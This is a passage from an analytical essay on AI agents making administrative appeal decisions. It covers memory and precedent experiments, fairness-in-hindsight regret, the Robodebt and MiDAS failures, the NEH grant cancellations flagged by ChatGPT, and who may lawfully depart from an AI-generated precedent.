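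An agent that adds its own decisions to the store can later retrieve its mistakes as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), using agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved the most similar past tasks and what it had done in them. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four rules for what to store.

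| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that were close enough to the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new in all three tasks, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. To check that bad records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the outputs corrected. The agent that stored everything fell further behind this corrected version as it handled more tasks. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, and newer models may copy less. The similarity between new and stored outputs also appeared in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

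The best rule in the table is also the hardest to apply, because the agency must know the correct answer. It may know the answer in a clear case, such as an appeal filed within 11 days. In a close case like Webb's, the nearest substitute is a referee's approval. If referees sign whatever the system recommends, their approval filters out very little and the agency stores almost everything.

An agent may also store general lessons. After Webb's appeal, it might write itself a note to accept late appeals whenever the claimant was waiting for the agency. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that kept such lessons with agents that wrote new guidance for each task from the original records and then threw it away. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation and online shopping. The agents that threw their guidance away did better in all four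 comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a bad lesson leads an agent to act badly, and that the agent later draws the same lesson from the record of those actions. Their evidence for this loop is limited. Lessons that descended from a suspect lesson were themselves suspect more often in most of the settings they examined, but harder tasks could have produced the same pattern. In a separate test on 30 tasks, giving an agent deliberately wrong lessons lowered its success rate only from 23 to 20 per cent, while correct ones raised it to 40. Written lessons can therefore be useful if somebody has checked them, but the agency should not adopt an agent's unchecked note about Webb as its policy on promised phone calls.

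### Removing a bad precedent

Suppose the agency decides that Webb should have lost and deletes his case. By then the system may have accepted Ortiz because of Webb, and three more people because of Ortiz. Those four cases are still in the case base, where the next search will find them. The tribunal in Pepa had a similar problem with decisions that copied an interpretation of an older statute.

The same thing happens to agents that write their own notes. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a faulty lesson leaves behind the records of what the agent did because of it, and any later lessons drawn from those records. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, studied language models that remember conversations with a user. Removing the messages that the user asked the models to forget was not enough, because other messages in the conversation depended on the removed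 ones and preserved the information.

Copies can also survive deletion in ordinary software. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a memory system wrote 967 new entries from 2,795 turns of conversation, so most of its store was the model's own writing. Version 2.2.1 of the memory program mem0 saves the text of a deleted entry in its history table.

Ohrimenko's solution is to record which messages depend on which others, so that the software can trace what must be removed. An agency could do the same by storing, with each decision, the past cases that were in the model's input. It would then have a list of everyone whose case might have depended on Webb's. The list would be too long, since a case can be in the input without affecting the result, but someone could review it. The agency would also have to keep Webb's file for its records and exclude it only from the search.

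### What GPT did with a reasoned precedent

Court precedents usually include reasons as well as outcomes, unlike the past cases in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal about a military commander who had supplied another army. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding that army's crimes without having specifically directed his help towards them. Some runs included an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while others included a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversing the conviction.

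GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported it and in about 76 per cent of runs when precedent opposed it. The federal judges in the study were, if anything, more likely to uphold the conviction when precedent was against it. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. In those cases, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did.

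GPT-4o therefore gave the precedent more weight than the judges did, but it was far from treating it as binding. The earlier ruling was only persuasive, so GPT-4o did not have to follow it. It also worked from its own summary of the ruling, because the full materials were too long. Newer models can read the full text, and most of those that Posner and Saran tested also followed the precedent to some degree. GPT-4.1 was erratic, as its decisions shifted toward the precedent at a temperature of 1 and away from it at 0.7.

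GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. Those mentions are weak evidence that precedent affected the result. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, the precedent no longer influenced its decisions, yet 89 per cent of its explanations still mentioned precedent.

Following precedent more closely doesn't necessarily make GPT a better judge. Posner and Saran note that law students who took the same test decided much as GPT-4o did, and few people would replace experienced judges with students. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic defendant may be correcting an injustice the rule's writers did not foresee. Posner and Saran would limit AI to minor disputes with mechanical rules, subject to human review. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score in their later test about a car accident, where the legally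 correct answer was clearer.

Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their explanations. If officials at a benefits agency did the same, the next claimant could not tell why someone else had won, or argue that the same reason applied to her. Under a presumption of consistency, an official may depart from precedent out of concern for a claimant, but has to say so.

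### Copying an outcome or following a reason

Suppose Webb won because the agency had promised to call him back and didn't. An agent that copies outcomes would accept an appeal if the file looks like Webb's, while an agent that follows the reason would accept it if the agency broke a promise to call. Both would accept Ortiz's appeal, so her case doesn't show which kind of agent decided it. The two agents would disagree about someone whose file reads almost exactly like Webb's but who only assumed that the agency would call. They might also disagree about someone who was waiting for a promised letter and described it in completely different words.

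Past cases had much influence on DeepSeek only when they closely resembled the request it was deciding. When Yao and colleagues instead showed it near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded outcomes fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too little to distinguish from zero. But DeepSeek may have been responding largely to similar wording, because the near-copies of the original request shared most of its text and differed in a fact that mattered. An agency can test this in its own system by swapping the recorded outcomes and by varying the wording and the decisive fact separately.

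*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) gives models the harder task of listing every significant distinction between a new case and a precedent. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't play it down. If Webb was waiting for a phone call and Ortiz for an email, the agency could point out the difference, but Ortiz could answer that it had promised them both a reply. If the agency had called Ortiz back on day five, she would have no such answer. A model that can't tell these two differences apart can't be relied on to follow the reason Webb succeeded.

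Chen and Zhang's method makes past outcomes binding but leaves out the reasons for them. The model determines whether a past case applies without having to give a reason. If it relies on similar wording, the agency still ends up copying outcomes. An agency could instead store a short, approved reason with each precedent and have the model check whether that reason holds in the new file and provide a supporting quotation. Software would then apply the precedent's outcome unless someone gave a sufficient reason to depart from it.

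None of these experiments tested that arrangement, and the model could still misread the file. But a referee can check in a minute whether the agency promised to call Ortiz back, which is much easier than checking how much the word "approve" at the end of somebody else's case influenced a model.

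## What does consistency cost when the first decision was wrong or conditions change?

An AI agent that reliably follows precedents will also follow the bad ones. Suppose that 120 claimants appeal late over two years because they were waiting for a promised call, and that each time the agency's system runs, it has an 80 per cent chance of deciding correctly whether this excuses the delay. If it decides every case afresh, it makes about 24 mistakes, probably between 15 and 33. If it has to repeat its first answer, the average is still 24, but it has an 80 per cent chance of making no mistakes and a 20 per cent chance of getting all 120 cases wrong.

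In this example, binding bunches mistakes together without increasing their average number. It also stops the agency from using anything it learns from the early cases.

### Similar people, similar treatment

Computer scientists have worked out what that lost learning costs, starting from a definition called individual fairness. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012. It requires similar people to receive similar treatment, within a limit that depends on how similar they are. Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, apply it to decisions on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the size of a loan:

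|x₁ − x₂| ≤ K × d

Here x₁ and x₂ are the decisions for two people, d is the distance between the two people, and K is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. Suppose an agency awards grants of up to $10,000, K is 0.5, and two applicants are 0.2 apart. Their grants may differ by at most a tenth of the maximum, or $1,000. If the distance is zero, as it is for Ortiz and Webb, the decisions must be identical whatever K is.

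Dwork and colleagues admitted that choosing the distance measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose one publicly. Their original definition also compares probabilities, so it would allow a system to accept Webb and refuse Ortiz if both had the same 55 per cent chance of acceptance. Gupta and Kamble compare the decisions themselves, which is what matters to Ortiz.

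The original definition ignores time, and Gupta and Kamble extend it in two ways. Fairness across time applies the limit to every pair of decisions, whenever the agency makes them. Fairness in hindsight compares a decision only with earlier ones, and only sets a minimum:

x(later) ≥ x(earlier) − K × d

If an earlier applicant got $6,000, fairness across time requires that a later applicant at a distance of 0.2 get between $5,000 and $7,000. Fairness in hindsight requires only that the later applicant get at least $5,000, and allows up to the full $10,000. Under fairness in hindsight, grants to identical applicants can therefore rise over the years but never fall.

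If the agency accepted Webb's appeal, both rules require it to accept Ortiz's. If it wrongly refused Webb's, fairness across time requires it to refuse Ortiz's too, which is the levelling-down problem again. Fairness in hindsight lets it accept hers. Webb might then feel unfairly treated, but fairness in hindsight requires his refusal to be consistent only with the decisions made before it.

### What the agency loses by not learning

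Gupta and Kamble measure the loss from consistency as regret, which is the total benefit the best fixed rule would have produced minus the benefit the actual decisions produced. The best fixed rule is the one that somebody who knew all the facts from the start would choose, subject to individual fairness. An agency with that knowledge could adopt the rule on the first day and never change it, so neither extension would reduce the benefit it produced. The loss arises because agencies have to learn the facts over time.

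Suppose an agency offers training grants of up to $1,000 to 1,000 applicants who are alike in every relevant respect. Each grant produces either twice its cost in public benefits or nothing. The agency knows that the success rate is either 75 or 25 per cent (probabilities taken from an example by Gupta and Kamble), but not which. At 75 per cent, each dollar gains 50 cents on average, so everyone should get $1,000. At 25 per cent, each dollar loses 50 cents on average, so nobody should get anything.

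Under fairness across time, the first grant sets the amount of every later one. The safest choice is $500. Whichever success rate is true, this does $250 worse per applicant than the best policy, or $250,000 worse over 1,000 applicants. The agency would soon learn the best policy from the results of the early grants, but it isn't allowed to act on them.

Gupta and Kamble prove that if two possible states of the world call for different rules, then in at least one of them regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. This covers nearly every setting where the agency has something to learn. They also consider letting the limit loosen over time, but that doesn't help with identical applicants, because the limit is a multiple of the distance between them and so stays at zero.

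Fairness in hindsight allows a better method, which Gupta and Kamble call Cautious Fair Exploration. The agency first gives everyone the same small amount and watches the results. Once the evidence is strong enough, it switches to the best fair rule that still gives everyone at least that amount.

In the example, the trial grant is $1. Each success triples the odds that the success rate is 75 per cent, and each failure divides them by three. With 1,000 applicants, the trial continues until the odds reach 1,000 to 1 in either direction. This requires seven more successes than failures, or the reverse (3⁷ is 2,187), and takes about 14 grants on average. The agency then raises the grant to $1,000 or leaves it at $1.

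| Rule | Regret if 75% of grants succeed | Regret if 25% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness across time, every grant $500 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Fairness in hindsight, starting at $1 | about $7,200 | about $700 |
| Presumption of consistency, starting at $1,000 | about $200 | about $7,000 |

The last row, which is not from Gupta and Kamble, describes an agency that starts with full grants and treats odds of 1,000 to 1 as sufficient reason to stop paying them. It demands as much evidence as the cautious method and loses about as little, because it can move in either direction. So the quarter-million-dollar loss comes from forbidding departures altogether, while requiring strong evidence before a departure loses only about 14 cases.

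Small decisions may teach the agency very little, a weakness of the cautious method that Gupta and Kamble discuss. A $1 grant, for example, doesn't buy any training. Their formula gives a trial grant of about $32 if the information from each grant shrinks in proportion to its size, and $100 if it shrinks with the square of the size. When the number of applicants rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the guaranteed ceiling on regret rises by a factor of about 1.7 if small grants are as informative as large ones, 17 in the proportional case and 36 in the squared case. Under fairness across time, regret rises by a factor of 100.

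An earlier version of the paper, Gupta and Kamble's *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018), proves that no method satisfying fairness in hindsight can do much better than this in the worst case. It also shows how much of the loss comes from the one-way rule. In one of its examples, a single full-sized decision would reveal the truth, so an agency that could reverse its decisions would never lose more than it lost on one bad decision, but under fairness in hindsight it could never take that decision back.

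The cautious method fits late appeals poorly because an agency can't partly accept one. The agency can learn whether a late claimant would have won only by accepting the appeal, but under fairness in hindsight it must then accept every similar appeal that follows.

The method also disadvantages the first applicants. In the example, 14 people get $1 and the fifteenth may get $1,000. Unless the agency reopens the first 14 cases, only later applicants benefit from what it learned from them.

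### Limited budgets and mistaken grants

In Gupta and Kamble's model, one person's grant never reduces what is left for the next, but real grant programmes run out of money. Suppose an agency has $1 million for the year, expects 1,000 applicants and gives each of them $1,000. If 1,500 people apply, the last 500 are also entitled to $1,000 each under the ratchet, but the agency has no money left to pay them. The agency could instead plan for 1,500 applicants and give each of them $666. If only 1,000 then apply, it must either leave a third of the money unspent or pay late applicants more, which rewards people for applying late. German law is more practical because it lets an authority that is short of money end a practice for everyone.

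A mistaken grant does lasting damage under the ratchet because it sets a minimum award for everyone whose case matches the recipient's, and a slightly lower minimum for everyone whose case is similar. With the figures used earlier, an agency that awards $10,000 by mistake owes at least $9,000 to anyone whose case is at a distance of 0.2 from the recipient's.

Run-to-run variation makes such mistakes very likely. Suppose a system wrongly accepts a certain kind of late appeal in 5 per cent of runs. A correct refusal does not prevent the agency from accepting the next such appeal, but the first wrong acceptance binds it to accept all later ones. On average, the first wrong acceptance occurs by the 20th case, and it has a 92 per cent chance of occurring within 50.

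Fairness in hindsight also assumes that everyone affected agrees on which decision is better. That is reasonable for a loan or a grant, but a former employer can appeal against an award of unemployment benefits. If the agency may only become more lenient towards late appeals, any employers who benefit will do so at claimants' expense.

### When conditions change

Gupta and Kamble considered treating time as a difference between people, which would let an agency depart further from a decision as the decision aged. They rejected the idea because an agency could then treat a member of one group well and a similar member of another group badly a year later, with no reason except the date.

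But their results assume that the agency doesn't know the right policy and that this policy stays the same. They leave changing conditions as an open problem. In the training example, suppose the success rate falls from 75 to 25 per cent after the first 1,000 applicants because the local employers have closed. The ratchet still requires $1,000 grants, and each now loses $500 on average, so the next 1,000 applicants would cost the public $500,000.

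The agency can often avoid this by describing the change as a fact about the new cases. If it opens a chat service that answers questions about appeals within minutes, someone who then waits a week for a phone call has a weaker excuse than Ortiz did, because they could have used the chat service. The agency can distinguish Ortiz's case on that ground, but not merely because it is three years old, and it must apply the same distinction to all later cases.

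Letting precedents expire may not free an agency from an early decision. Heidari and Krause, whose work Gupta and Kamble discuss, require similar treatment only for people who arrive within a fixed period of each other. Suppose the period is a month and identical cases arrive every week. Each week's decision has to match the one before, so December's still has to match January's. The agency could decide differently only after a gap of more than a month between cases, and a busy agency may never have one.

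### The same mistake, thousands of times

Two government systems provide examples of repeated error. Both automated decisions using fixed rules rather than language models, so they can't be used to estimate how often a language model would make mistakes.

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to find people it had overpaid in social security benefits. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. A casual worker might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she was on benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden half her income. Unless she could explain the discrepancy, the government would decide that she owed it money.

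The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on income averaging. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. In the court's view, it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits don't earn a steady income.

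Robodebt's decisions were consistent with each other but not with those of the tribunal that heard appeals. Beach (2026), a judge of the same court, notes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government continued the scheme despite legal advice that income averaging was unlawful and many tribunal rulings against it. A duty to follow only the agency's own past decisions would have entrenched the error, whereas a duty that ranked the tribunal's decisions above the agency's could have ended it years earlier.

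Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with a system called MiDAS, which found people guilty of fraud and imposed penalties of up to four times the money involved. The agency later checked 22,427 of the cases the computer had decided alone. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

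The agency then turned to about 28,000 further cases, in which staff had played some part (Associated Press, 2017). Figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) show that it was reversing about 47.5 per cent of these, so staff had still let through many false accusations. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their reversal rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

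### Being shut out everywhere

Individual officials also make arbitrary decisions, and it isn't obvious that a machine's are worse. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision often wrongs nobody. A hiring manager who only interviews people with purple shoelaces is using a poor way to find good staff, but any duty the manager has to hire efficiently is not owed to the applicants. They make exceptions for racial and other discrimination, for broken commitments, and for areas such as criminal justice where people have other rights at stake.

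Their answer changes when many employers use the same tool. A person rejected by one eccentric manager can apply elsewhere, but if every firm uses the same software, that person is rejected everywhere. For Creel and Hellman, the harm is this exclusion from a whole area of opportunity. An accurate tool can cause it too, but then there is at least some reason for the exclusion, which is missing when the tool is arbitrary.

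The total number of errors can be the same whether employers share one screening tool or use different ones. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to 20 employers, and every tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If all the employers use the same tool, 100 people are rejected by all 20 employers and the other 900 by none, which makes 2,000 wrong rejections. If the employers use 20 different tools with independent errors, there are still about 2,000 wrong rejections, but the average applicant gets two and practically nobody gets 20.

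Buying from different suppliers may not achieve that independence. Creel and Hellman note that image-recognition models trained on the same photographs tend to fail in the same ways. Such models label a squirrel leaning on a wet stone as a sea lion because they rely on the texture of the background. Agencies could have the same problem if they buy different products built on the same language model, or on models trained on much the same text.

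Public benefits differ from hiring in two ways. First, the law sets the criteria for the agency's decision, so an arbitrary refusal wrongs Ortiz even if it happens only once. This is compatible with Creel and Hellman's claim about isolated decisions, which they limit to areas without specific criteria. Second, Ortiz can't take her appeal to a rival agency, so a single refusal shuts her out completely. She is even worse off if the same model also handles her food assistance and housing.

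### Would some randomness help?

Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models that are about equally accurate and picking one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. Two models each find nine of the ten, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. Neither model is better, so an employer loses nothing by alternating between them, and neither Juan nor Alice is shut out of every job. There is also a reason for each selection, since some model ranked that person among the best.

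This works because job applicants get many chances, whereas Ortiz has one appeal. If every model in the pool wrongly refuses 10 per cent of deserving appeals, picking one at random still leaves 10 per cent wrongly refused, though not necessarily the same people. Random selection also makes Webb and Ortiz more likely to get different answers. If the agency treats the first decision as a precedent, the randomness achieves even less, because the software picks a model once and the result binds everybody afterwards.

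Randomness makes more sense where the same applicant returns repeatedly for separate decisions. A small charity that applies for a grant every year could lose every time because one model scores its writing style poorly. Picking a model at random from a pool for each application would give the charity a real chance in some years. The agency would have to accept that two equally good charities might get different results in the same year.

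For a one-off decision, it is better for a different decision-maker to hear the appeal. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 deserving claimants and all 100 appeal. The same model would probably refuse most of them again. A second model that also errs 10 per cent of the time, but independently, would refuse only ten. A human referee may be a better choice than a second model, since two models are more likely to make the same mistakes. Either way, this helps only the claimants who appeal.

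Many people don't appeal wrong decisions. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that in August 2017 Michigan finished reviewing more than 62,000 fraud cases against people who had not appealed, and reversed about 44,000 of them. Those fraud findings would have stayed on record if the agency had relied on appeals to correct its mistakes.

### Is a uniform error easier to find and undo?

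A defender of consistency can reply that one mistake repeated 120 times is better than 24 unrelated ones, because the agency only has to find the repeated mistake once. In the late-appeals example, if the agency has a 50% chance of discovering a wrong precedent and then corrects every case, the average number of lasting mistakes falls from 24 to 12. Finding one of 24 unrelated mistakes does little to help the agency find the other 23.

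The reply works better for undoing errors than for finding them. A perfectly consistent system never gives the conflicting answers that would expose a mistake, so someone has to spot it from a single file. Sometimes that is easy. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* recounts how an algorithm in Arkansas cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", which anyone who read the file could have seen was absurd. But if a system refuses people on the ground that waiting for a phone call is not good cause, each refusal looks reasonable even if all of them are wrong.

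An error can continue after it is found if the people in charge won't act. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going for almost three more years.

Once the government conceded, uniformity made the error easier to correct. A single set of court declarations covered every debt that rested only on averaging, so there was no need for 433,000 separate hearings. By the 2021 settlement, the government had already refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million. It could do this because everyone agreed on the defect and the affected debts could be identified from the records.

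The debts affected people differently, and those effects are taking much longer to put right. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement, with up to A$475 million in compensation. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of losses such as psychiatric illness. Beach expects the last of the individual payments to be made by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

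Michigan couldn't cancel all its computer-determined fraud findings at once, because about 30 per cent of those it reviewed held up. The computer had applied the same procedure to everybody, so the agency had to go through the files to see which findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) dates the end of automatic fraud decisions to August 2015, so the clean-up took another two years.

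An AI agent's errors may resemble Michigan's more than Australia's. If the agency has recorded the reason for each decision in a standard form, it can search for everyone it refused despite a promised call and reverse those refusals together. If the reasons appear only in differently worded letters, it will miss some. The error may also depend on how claimants word their appeals, in which case the agency can't use one wrongful refusal to identify the others.

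## Who may depart from an earlier decision, and how?

An agency that discovers a bad precedent needs someone with the power to set it aside. An AI agent can produce a different answer after an update or just on a second run, but that doesn't authorise anyone to treat Ortiz differently from Webb. A federal court in New York dealt with a related problem in May 2026, after the US government had used ChatGPT to help cancel grants.

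### The grants that ChatGPT flagged

In April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds research, books and museums. According to McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, led the selection. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He copied its reasons into the spreadsheets used for the final list. ChatGPT flagged repairs to the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany as related to DEI because they would celebrate the culture of the period.

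The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. Judge McMahon rejected this, because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason for flagging it. McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The court found violations of free speech and equal protection and ordered the government to rescind the terminations. The government appealed in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

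The ruling concerns constitutional rights, not precedent, but it supports treating the acceptance of Webb's appeal as the agency's own decision. The agency chose the system, wrote its instructions and sent the letter, so it can't tell Ortiz that a model version it no longer uses was responsible. A recommendation that a referee rejected is only a draft, because nobody adopted it.

The court also asked who had the power to cancel the grants. Each grant was an earlier decision, normally made by the NEH's chair after peer review and a recommendation from an advisory council. Michael McDonald, who then led the NEH, disagreed with Fox that a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI. The government cancelled that grant anyway. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set new priorities for future grants within the law, but held that DOGE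 had no authority to cancel existing ones, since Congress had given it no power over them.

A model version has no statutory authority either. If a new version would refuse Ortiz, its output is a proposal to depart from Webb's case, and only an official with the power to depart can accept that proposal.

### From a conflict to a decision

Someone first has to notice that a new decision conflicts with an earlier one. Before the letter goes out, the agency should search for similar cases by their facts and look for acceptances as well as refusals. A system that drafts a refusal and then searches for support may find only other refusals. Software can compare the draft with the outcomes of the similar cases and hold the letter if they differ.

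The next question is whether the agency can distinguish the earlier case. The NEH grants show why an AI agent can't be free to pick any difference it likes. ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but not a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. It cleared the Texas programme on the ground that the programme "focuses on veterans", which was true of both projects. The two decisions would still have passed Horty's consistency test, because only the flagged project focused on Chinese Americans. McMahon held that the government could not use that difference to tell the projects apart. The agency's approved list of factors therefore has to limit which differences count.

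If there is no permitted difference between Ortiz's case and Webb's, the conflict is real and the file should go to someone who can overrule the Webb decision, usually an appeal board or the head of the agency. Ortiz and her former employer should each receive a copy of the earlier decision, without Webb's name, and a chance to comment.

The claimant also needs an answer soon, because she may have no income. If the precedent favours her, the agency could follow it for now and let the board change the position for later cases. If it is a refusal that now looks wrong, following it would repeat the harm, so the board should see the file first.

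This need not take much of the board's time. Suppose the agency gets 600 late appeals a year, 200 of them match a precedent, and the agent's draft contradicts the precedent in 5 per cent of those 200. The board would then get ten files a year. Even if a model update raised the share to 16 per cent, the board would get 32.

The board's review is worth little if the board approves everything. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) recommends tracking how often officials reject an AI system's proposals, and requiring officials to write their own reasons in the most serious cases. If an official ought to reject one proposal in ten, there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that 50 in a row will all deserve approval.

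Finally, the agency has to record its new position, including who made the change, when and why. It should also mark the old precedent so that the next search doesn't return it as good law, and keep its working papers. In the NEH case, the government at first produced only 23 documents to explain about 1,400 terminations. The court ordered it to produce more, including the shared spreadsheet at the centre of the review.

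### Can a model write the reasons?

American administrative lawyers disagree about whether the board could lawfully have a model draft its explanation for abandoning the Webb precedent. Most are writing about regulations, which involve more policy than a single appeal does, but the duty to give reasons applies to both.

Bridget Dooling takes the strictest view. *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, which she wrote with Jordan Ascher for Notice & Comment, restates her argument that a justification drafted by AI can't be lawful because the official has a duty to do the reasoning. In the same symposium, Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel expect the question to arise rarely, because a court probably won't ask how an agency produced reasons that look adequate on their face unless something outside the document suggests that the agency relied too heavily on AI. Adam Crews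 adds that today's judges may want to know where the statute forbids AI drafting.

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, object mainly to rubber-stamping. They think an agency must explain why it chose its model, how it prompted the model and how it checked the output. They criticise a DOGE plan that gave a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal regulations. Nevada expects its referees to spend 10 to 30 minutes on a draft ruling. An appeal file is much shorter than the record behind a regulation, so that may be enough time, but Pasquale cites experts who worry that a court could not correct a mistaken AI ruling once a referee had signed it, because courts defer to referees on disputed facts.

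In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese argues that an agency may rely on an AI tool for a repeated task if it can show that the tool performs well, for example by comparing its answers with human decisions. A one-off policy choice has no such track record, so the agency has to analyse the consequences itself. On that view, an agency might use a model with good test results to apply the Webb precedent to hundreds of appeals. But the agency decides once for everybody whether to abandon the precedent, and the model's accuracy on past appeals is poor evidence that it would make that decision well.

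Part of the disagreement arises because people use "reasons" to mean both the justification for a decision and its cause. A justification shows that the facts and the law support the decision, and a reader can check it against the file. Reading the file can't confirm an account of what caused the system's output. For example, "Ortiz knew about the deadline and could have filed on time" might be a sound justification for refusing her even if the system actually refused her because of how she worded her appeal. The Regulatory Review warns that models, which learn partly from social media posts, may also rely on factors that Congress never meant an agency to consider.

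In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping wants the explanation to match the process that produced the decision. She cites the Supreme Court's *Chenery* ruling, under which an agency generally can't defend a decision with reasons it thought of afterwards. Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't solve this, since the steps may be plausible without being the ones it followed. But a model's reasons can meet *Chenery*'s timing requirement if the agency adopts them when it decides, even if they misdescribe what caused the decision. The law mostly requires a justification, though not every justification is acceptable. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived.

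Caputo points out that human officials also invent reasons after the fact. He would have courts ask mainly whether the agency had tested its AI system properly. If it had, they would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable. Courts would then avoid rewarding an agency for a persuasive explanation. But Ortiz needs to know why she lost when Webb won, and this approach would show her only how the system treats claimants in general.

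An agency can handle the two kinds of reason separately. For the justification, an official adopts a stated reason and the agency applies it to the next similar case. If the board refuses Ortiz because she knew about the deadline, it has to refuse others who knew, including people it would rather accept. This commitment makes it harder to invent a reason to suit a single case.

The agency can test a claim about what caused a decision by checking it against the system's behaviour in similar cases, as Caputo suggests. Suppose the draft's stated reason for refusing Ortiz is that she had read the letter by day two, a fact missing from Webb's file. The agency can remove that fact from her file and run the system on it 20 times, then add the fact to Webb's file and do the same. If the system still refuses her and accepts him in nearly every run, something else is causing the difference. The agency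 should then follow the precedent unless the board independently thinks that the reading date justifies a departure.

Unedited machine-written reasons are useful even when they are bad, because they can reveal discrimination. ChatGPT flagged one NEH grant on the stated ground that "The book explores a Black-led project". Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, notes that such open evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Claimants would lose that evidence if the agency kept only a polished final letter.

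### When an update amounts to a new rule

A new model version can change thousands of decisions without anyone proposing a departure in a particular case. Caputo therefore proposes that a "material model change" should trigger a duty to tell the public. He gives four kinds of effect for an agency to look for:

- The update substantially changes outcomes, such as the share of claims approved or how approvals fall across protected groups.
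- Different facts drive the decisions, for example medical evidence where work history used to matter most.
- Some people fare worse, even if accuracy improves overall.
- The agency has moved to a different model architecture, which may need more scrutiny than retraining the old one.

After a material change, the agency would have to update its documentation of the system, give notice and explain what it expects to happen. This is less than the full American procedure for making a regulation, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and answers the important ones. Caputo fears that requiring the full procedure for every small adjustment would freeze the use of AI. As an example of how slow it can be, he cites a recent revision of the air-quality limit for fine particles, which took three years and 700,000 comments to change one number. Most commercial model versions last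 between one and two years, so at that speed the supplier would retire a version before the agency had finished consulting on it.

He makes an exception for an update that alters the standard the agency actually applies. He thinks the agency has then amended its rule and should follow the ordinary procedure for doing so. A court might disagree, because American agencies may also change policy through individual decisions, as the FCC did when it ruled on Bono's swearing, and an agency could say that it was doing the same through its new model version.

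The test of outcomes can also miss changed decisions if new approvals and new refusals cancel out, leaving the approval rate the same. Caputo's test of reasoning might detect these changes, but one method he suggests, comparing a network's internal activity before and after retraining, needs access that suppliers of closed models don't give.

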